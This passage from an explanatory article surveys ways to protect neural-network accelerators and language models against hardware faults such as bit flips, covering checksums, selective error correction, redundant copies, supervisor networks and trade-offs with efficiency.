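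Liu and Chen saw no collapses in 1,000 random trials per model, but they caution that this doesn't guarantee zero risk. The result is consistent with a collapse rate of up to about 0.3%. The defence also helped against deliberately chosen bit flips. Without it, eight models collapsed after 2 to 18 flips. With it, two of them lasted for 79 and 99 flips, and the other six had not collapsed after 100.

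On an NVIDIA H200 GPU, the defence increased storage by less than 0.6%. Processing the prompt took 5.2% to 14.1% longer, and generating each new token (a word or part of one) took 0.5% to 9.8% longer. The tests covered only faults in the 8-bit weights of the main matrices. They excluded the scales that convert those weights back to real values, even though one wrong scale affects a whole group of weights.

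### Checking matrix multiplications

Checksums detect errors in a matrix multiplication by using a shortcut to calculate what its rows and columns should add up to. Suppose the chip multiplies these two matrices:

| Inputs | Weights | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 7 |
| 3, 1 | 0, 3 | 6, 6 |

To check the columns, the program adds up each column of the inputs, which gives 4 and 3, and multiplies these sums by the weights. The results are 4 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 8 and 4 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 13, which match the output's column sums, 2 + 6 and 7 + 6. To check the rows, it adds up each row of the weights, which gives 3 and 3, and multiplies the inputs by these sums. The results are 9 and 12, which match the output's row sums, 2 + 7 and 6 + 6.

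If a fault turns the 7 into 15, the first row adds up to 17 instead of 9 and the second column to 21 instead of 13. The wrong value must be where that row and column cross. Both sums are too high by 8, so the program subtracts 8 and recovers the 7. This works for an error of any size, which is an advantage over range restriction.

In the beam tests by Gnad and colleagues, checksums corrected about 60% of YOLOv1's silent corruptions. They also left fewer critical corruptions than error-correcting memory did, because checksums can repair arithmetic errors.

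Checksums add little arithmetic. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, and the two checks add about two million. But the program also has to read the matrices again, and Gnad and colleagues put the overhead for large networks at more than 60%.

Checksums also miss some errors and can't locate others. If a bit flips in a stored weight before the program calculates the checksums, the multiplication and the check use the same wrong weight, so they agree. Two errors in the same column can cancel in its sum, and a scheduler fault that ruins a whole block leaves too many wrong values to locate. Rounding makes floating-point sums differ slightly, so the check must allow a small mismatch, and errors below that threshold pass.

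The checks also miss faults outside matrix multiplication, which takes up about 67% of the processing time in Darknet, the software that runs YOLO, according to *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes a version of the method that overwrites the last row and column of the matrices with checksums instead of enlarging them, which slightly reduces accuracy.

### Protecting only the most sensitive bits

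Since only a few bit positions are dangerous in most formats, a designer can protect those and leave the others alone. Li and colleagues applied this idea to the latches in an accelerator's arithmetic units. They considered three sturdier latch designs:

| Latch design | Area compared with a normal latch | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Suppresses particle strikes | 1.15 times | 6.3 times |
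| Stores the value redundantly | 2 times | 37 times |
| Triplicated | 3.5 times | 1,000,000 times |

Triplicating every latch would increase total latch area by 250%, while triplicating one in 16 would increase it by about 16%. Li and colleagues calculated the best mixture of the three latch designs for AlexNet, using the strongest where a flip does the most harm. This reduced latch failures by a factor of 100 and increased latch area by about 20% in FP16 and about 25% in a 16-bit fixed-point format.

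The hundredfold reduction applies only to the latches, which cause few of the failures. For AlexNet in the fixed-point format, hardening the latches alone would lower the accelerator's total failure rate by less than 1%. Li and colleagues recommend latch hardening for systems whose buffers are already protected.

Error-correcting codes can protect the buffers, but their overhead is higher when the chip reads only a few bits at a time. The usual code for server memory adds 8 check bits to 64 data bits, or 12.5%, but a code of the same strength for 16 data bits needs 6 check bits, or 37.5%. Li and colleagues suggest range checks as a way to protect small buffers with less overhead.

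Selective ECC reduces the overhead by protecting only the stored parameters that can cause a critical corruption. Gnad and colleagues estimate that it would lower the share of critical corruptions from 1.77% to 0.03% in LeNet-5, and from 8.44% to 0.01% in ResNet-18. These estimates are theoretical and cover only memory errors. Beam tests of ordinary ECC suggest that errors in logic would remain.

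Any selective method also depends on finding the right bits to protect, and random testing can miss rare ones. The right bits may change when the owner retrains or replaces the network.

### Running copies

Modular redundancy doesn't require anyone to know which bits are dangerous, but the extra copies use more computing resources. On a small computer with a fixed deadline, running three copies may force the designer to choose a smaller and less accurate network.

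*NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this loss by using two different networks instead of three identical copies. The networks have the same layout but start training from different random weights, so they make different mistakes. Averaging their answers is usually more accurate than using either one alone.

NAPER also stores the sum of each pair of corresponding weights. If the two weights are 0.4 and −0.1, the stored sum is 0.3. When a fault turns the 0.4 into 0.9, the sum no longer matches. A checksum for each network then shows which one is damaged, and the software recovers the weight by subtraction: 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. Until the repair is finished, NAPER uses only the undamaged network's output. Because NAPER checks for damage before it averages the outputs, a hugely inflated weight can't dominate the result.

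On a small NVIDIA computer, NAPER was about 40% faster than triple redundancy and, at the tightest deadlines, 4.2 percentage points more accurate. With a 200-millisecond deadline and 100 classes, an unprotected network reached nearly 75% accuracy, NAPER about 74% and triple redundancy about 67%. NAPER uses as much memory as triple redundancy, because it stores two networks and a set of sums that takes up as much space as a third. It protects stored parameters but not logic circuits, and it can't repair a layer if faults hit more than one of the three stored sets.

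Rajagede and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which stores a checksum for each layer and reloads damaged layers from disk. It needed less than 2% extra memory but missed some deadlines while reloading. It may be the better choice for protecting stored weights in a system that can pause briefly.

Safe-NEureka, the accelerator that Tedeschi and colleagues designed for satellites, can switch redundancy on and off. It has a four-by-four array of processing elements, split into two halves. In performance mode, the halves work on different parts of a layer. In redundancy mode, both calculate the same part and the chip compares the results. One half runs a clock cycle behind the other, so a brief disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both. If the results differ, the chip repeats that part, so it doesn't need a third copy.

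Tedeschi and colleagues triplicated the controller in both modes. This more than tripled the controller's area, but the controller is only about a tenth of the accelerator. Without this protection, most controller faults with a visible effect led to wrong results rather than a hang. For example, a corrupted counter could end a loop too early.

The researchers simulated 100,000 random faults in each of several tests. In an unprotected version of the accelerator, 6.5% to 7.6% of faults produced a wrong result. In redundancy mode, 0.20% to 0.25% did, a reduction of about 96%. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the voters and the error-correcting circuits, which have no backup.

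The protected accelerator is 15% larger. On a typical layer, redundancy mode cuts its speed by 48% and its energy efficiency by 53%, while performance mode cuts them by 5% and 11%. A satellite could therefore use redundancy mode to avoid a collision and performance mode to sort photographs.

Redundancy mode spends part of this effort on errors that later layers would have absorbed, because it repeats the work after any mismatch.

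Repeating a calculation doesn't help against a permanent defect either, since the broken half will keep producing mismatches. Tedeschi and colleagues describe two other designs that have spare units redo the work of defective ones, for about 3% more chip area. Both must first run a self-test to find the defect, so they are too slow to catch a transient error, and they lose performance once defects outnumber spares.

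### A second network as supervisor

Cano-Páez and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and train a much smaller one to detect implausible patterns in its output scores. In their example, a flipped bit makes a digit recogniser label a handwritten 5 as a 7. The score for "6" is usually the lowest when the digit really is a 7, but here it is among the highest, which suggests an error.

Cano-Páez and colleagues tested an error-detecting supervisor on five image classifiers by flipping a single bit in a 16-bit fixed-point parameter. The supervisor caught 91% to 95% of the resulting misclassifications and increased the number of parameters by only 0.3% to 1.1%. It can't correct an error, so they suggest reloading the parameters after an alarm and repeating the calculation.

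The bigger problem is false alarms. The supervisor wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 12% of correct predictions. For a camera taking ten images a second, that would mean a false alarm about every four seconds at best and more than once a second at worst. The rate on a healthy chip may be lower, because half of the correct predictions in the test came from networks with a harmless fault. But the test left out images that the healthy network misclassifies, and those might set off more alarms.

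### Efficiency and fault tolerance

Pruning, number formats with fewer bits, lower voltage and approximate arithmetic all save energy, but each can reduce the margin that lets a network tolerate faults.

In the two-class example based on the formula by Huang, Xue and colleagues, faults that add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score change the answer 1.7% of the time. Approximate arithmetic, used to save energy, has the same effect if it adds the same amount of noise. If both are present and independent, the answer changes 6.7% of the time, about twice the sum of the separate risks. Tests of approximate arithmetic on a fault-free chip and of faults on a chip with exact arithmetic would miss this increase.

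Clipping depends on the same margin for error, because it leaves a moderate error for the network to absorb. Approximate arithmetic already uses up some of that margin. Approximation also weakens modular redundancy. Cano-Páez and colleagues describe designs that save hardware by making the copies approximate, but these designs mask fewer errors. If healthy copies return 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02, the voter has to accept differences that small, so it can't detect a fault that causes an error of the same size.

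The devices with the tightest power budgets may need protection most. Designers of small devices often lower the voltage to save power, which causes more errors, and the same tight budgets limit how much protection they can add, according to *RAPID-DNN*. *RAPID-DNN* proposes dividing a network's layers among several accelerators according to how sensitive each layer is to faults. In simulations with five image classifiers, this raised accuracy under faults by an average of 9.81 percentage points compared with a division that ignored faults, but increased running time by 2.38% and energy use by 3.34%. The method covers only transient faults.

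Pruning removes spare weights that absorb some faults, but it also frees memory for stronger protection. If a network still works well with a third of its weights, three copies of the pruned version fit into roughly the original memory, and the system can take a vote among them. Cano-Páez and colleagues mention a similar design that triplicates the critical parts of a network and removes redundant parameters to offset the overhead.

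Some changes improve efficiency and resilience together. A number format with no more range than the network needs saves energy and keeps errors small. In Liu and Chen's tests, QuaRot, a rotation method designed to compress language models, prevented collapses from random bit flips as effectively as their own defence did.
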